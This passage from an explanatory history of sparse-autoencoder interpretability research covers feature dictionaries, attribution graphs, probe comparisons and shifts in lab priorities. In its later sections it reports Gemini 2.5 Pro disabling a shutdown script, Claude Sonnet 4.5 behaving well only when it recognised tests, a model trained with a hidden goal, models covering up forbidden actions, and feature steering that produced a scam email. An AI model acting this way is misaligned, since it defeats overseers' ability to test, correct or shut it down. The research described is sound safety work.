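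The next step came from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London whose investors included Sam Bankman-Fried. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested SAEs on artificial data they had made by mixing known features, so they could check the results. With a suitable penalty and a large enough dictionary, the SAE recovered nearly all the features. Results from a small language model were less clear. The researchers didn't know how many features to expect, so they looked for settings at which dictionaries of different sizes agreed.

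In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and three others reported results from open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their affiliations included the MATS training programme, the volunteer research group EleutherAI and Apollo Research, a new safety organisation. They thanked OpenAI for credits to use its models and the cloud company CoreWeave for computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues scored interpretability with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a feature's activations and writes an explanation of what the feature detects. The model then uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. SAE features scored higher on average than neurons and than directions chosen by older statistical methods. They also let the team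 change which name a model predicted, in the task Redwood had studied, with smaller changes to the activations.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later. Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis used a dictionary of 4,096, which included features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64-encoded text, none of which corresponded to a single neuron. One of the researchers also rated the interpretability of a sample of features and neurons on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

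The features did not capture everything the neurons did. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement that the MLP gave its predictions. The largest dictionary raised this to about 95%, but it had far more features to interpret.

Effective altruist support therefore mattered more to the later steps than to the first. People in safety organisations and programmes turned an academic technique into a standard tool, and Anthropic could use its investors' money to try it on a commercial model.

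### Millions of features in Claude and GPT-4

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main products. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on any token on average, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some features were quite abstract. One became active for coding errors in several programming languages, and others for flattery, deception or scam emails.

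The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. To test the feature's effect, the team split the layer's activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, changing nothing else. When they asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of this model for a day. In a more worrying demonstration, raising the scam-email feature made Claude write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

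These experiments show that some SAE directions affect a model in the way their names suggest. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that finding a deception feature in a model doesn't mean the model is deceiving anyone, since it also needs such a feature to process a story about a liar.

The team also reported that its dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of that dictionary's features never became active. The team thought that finding a full set of features with its current methods would take far more computing power than training Claude had.

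OpenAI reported similar work on GPT-4 in June 2024. Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens and reduced the share of dead features to 7%. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This supported the warning Ryan Greenblatt had given some six months earlier about incomplete explanations.

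### Following an answer from feature to feature

An SAE shows which features are present at one layer, but not how the model computed them. Transcoders, a variant of SAEs, help with this by predicting an MLP's output from its input using a few features, so they imitate what the MLP does. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used transcoders to find circuits in 2024, in another project from the MATS programme.

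In March 2025, Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published two papers that used a larger version to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σₖ≤ℓ Dₖ→ℓ fₖ

Here fₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, and Dₖ→ℓ contains the directions that those features write at layer ℓ. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. To study one prompt, the researchers built a replacement model:

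1. They ran Haiku on the prompt and recorded its activations, including how much weight each attention head gave to each position.
2. They swapped the MLPs for the transcoder's features and added an error term wherever the features did not reproduce the MLP's output exactly. The replacement then gave the same answer as Haiku.
3. They held the attention weights and the model's rescaling steps at their recorded values. With these fixed, the total input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
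4. They drew each contribution as an arrow, deleted the weak ones and grouped similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph. The size of each arrow is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to an "Austin" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1 contributes another 3. If an error term contributes −0.5, the contributions total 5.5.

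Lindsey and colleagues used the example "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the words "capital" and "state" activated features that make the model name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activated features that raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also had an arrow directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two steps of reasoning with a remembered association.

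The team then tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features, Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they replaced those features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". These results are better evidence than a probe could provide, because they show that Haiku uses the intermediate step and that the same step works for other states.

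Other graphs were more surprising. Haiku planned ahead when it wrote a rhyming couplet, even though it produces one token at a time. Features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the second line, and changing them changed the whole line.

Lindsey and colleagues said that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from that quarter. Even a short prompt could take several hours to work through. Error terms fill in whatever the features miss without explaining it, and without them the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. The replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

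The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they cannot show why a head attended to particular tokens, which is most of what needs explaining in an induction head. Attempts to explain attention patterns are at an early stage. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, the blogger nuppal (2026) trained separate transcoders for queries and keys in GPT-2, with about 10 to 20 features active on each token.

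An attribution graph describes only one prompt, which is a further obstacle to reading a network like a program. A general account would have to rely on the weights between features, which stay the same for every prompt. But features have to pass information through the narrow residual stream, so their connections interfere with each other too, as Turner, Wu and Batson explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). In Haiku, many of the weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A large weight can therefore suggest a connection that plays no part in the model's behaviour, even if every feature is clear. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic were still studying this problem in a one-layer transformer.

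### Tests against simpler methods

By early 2025, researchers had trained SAEs on many models but had rarely compared them on a practical task with tools that need less compute. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison on detecting prompts that ask for help with something harmful, even when the wording is unlike anything in the training examples.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on relevant ones, such as those for danger or violence.

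The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but paired it with a harmless task, such as counting its words. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises from those in training.

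The ordinary probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even in the final test. No single SAE feature could separate the two well. Probes with about 20 features learned the training examples but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even an ordinary probe did worse on the SAE's copy of the activations than on the originals, so part of the problem was that the copy had lost relevant information.

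SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues from the data, which probably improved the ordinary probe's results too.

Two other projects had reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes on more than 100 datasets under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or wrong labels. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing from the larger set brought no consistent gain. Simple methods were also about as good as SAEs at finding accidental patterns and bad labels, so even the question-mark discovery may not have required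 an SAE. The project came from Nanda's group in the MATS programme, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post.

The second project, a Stanford benchmark called AxBench, tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that asking for the desired content in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts.

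The steering result depended partly on how researchers chose the features. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out later in 2025 that a feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. When they kept only features with a suitable effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well. It came close to methods trained on labelled examples, though prompting is still easier for someone who already knows what they want.

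### Different dictionaries from the same data

Other researchers tested whether SAEs find a model's own features. If they do, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

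This could mean that much of each dictionary is arbitrary. It could also mean that the model has far more features than a dictionary can hold and each SAE finds a different selection, as the missing London boroughs would suggest. In either case, no single dictionary is the list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for.

Thomas Heap and colleagues at Bristol trained SAEs on untrained transformers, whose weights were still random. The automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Activations in a random network still depend on the input tokens, so an SAE can find a direction for a particular word, and a language model can easily explain that direction. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

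In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Meloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to report how uncertain it is. Adebayo and colleagues had made a similar case about saliency maps in 2018, also using random networks.

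Average interpretability scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues gave the extreme case of an SAE in which most features each detect one pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features reconstruct the rest of the activations. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active, so that an uninterpretable feature that is constantly active lowers the score more than one that is rarely active.

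The other standard measure, how accurately the autoencoder copies its input, has a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features, as Sharkey's team had. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Sharkey's team had got much better results, but on simpler data and with settings chosen to suit it.

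The experiments with Dallas and the Golden Gate Bridge still hold, since changing a feature had a specific effect that people would expect from its name. But each feature needs such a test before anyone relies on it, and nobody can test 34 million features by hand.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sam Marks, who had worked on truth probes and was by then at Anthropic, replied that Google DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson from its experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on a few understandable concepts. If they don't, that is evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general, rather than of SAEs in particular.

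The team answered that the experiment was only one of several reasons it had changed its mind. SAEs had failed on other practical tasks too, they had many known faults, and their few successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it "should not be this hard to find good use cases". The team's argument is more persuasive, though Marks's point explains why any single failure is weak evidence.

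Marks also granted that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, and that they should now be much less hopeful. He had never expected SAEs to lead to such a list. He saw them as a way to group activations that gives a partial view of a model. He also thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already.

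By then the two sides largely agreed that SAEs are best at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In *Position*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues use this to reconcile the conflicting results. Most of the failures came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, and so could collect examples and train a probe, while most of the successes came from searches for unknown concepts.

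The distinction fits Olah's original reason for wanting interpretability, which was that developers can only test for problems they think of. The best evidence for it is an auditing game that Marks and others ran at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and SAEs helped. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Marks later noted that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well. An outside auditor who cannot see the data could not run such a search.

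Marks thought that only about 35% of interpretability's value lay in such discoveries. He expected more value from cases where no data can separate good behaviour from bad. The vault problem is one such case, and SAEs have not solved it.

### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they regretted how they had approached this work. For months they had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced activations with a given number of features, without knowing how accurate it had to be to be useful. They learned much more once they tried to use SAEs for particular tasks.

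For each safety problem, the team now chooses a task that today's models can do and that would show progress on the problem, then tries the simplest methods first. By default, the team drops a line of research if it shows no promise after about two weeks.

Their main example came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations for this awareness and subtracted it, after which the rate rose to about 8%. This was a success for interpretability, but it used the simplest kind of steering, and directions from SAEs worked no better.

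In another case, interpretability wasn't needed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Several readers thought the team was giving up too much. The safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in a comment that scientists rarely know in advance what a discovery will be good for, and that asking which work would have the most impact within ten years would have discouraged Newton and Darwin. He found this way of choosing research "quite EA-flavored" and wondered whether the growth of effective altruism had steered a generation of safety researchers away from ambitious science. Others replied that most progress comes in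 small steps. Nanda's team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did.

Dan Hendrycks, another critic, blamed the movement for the opposite mistake, overvaluing ambitious interpretability research. He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of research problems, and thought the failure of the ambitious version was "entirely foreseeable". He attributed its long dominance partly to the safety community's worship of Olah as a genius. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since Ngo thinks the community neglected the kind of science that Hendrycks thinks it overvalued. Effective altruist funders had backed the ambitious programme without much evidence that it would produce useful results soon.

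Anthropic kept the larger aim for longer, but its methods were changing too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced an autoencoder that encodes activations as a written description instead of a list of features. One copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention it. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had earlier found little use for SAE probes.

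In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term agenda of breaking models into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the models rather than SAEs. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

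Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they have made faster progress on tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models in operation, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
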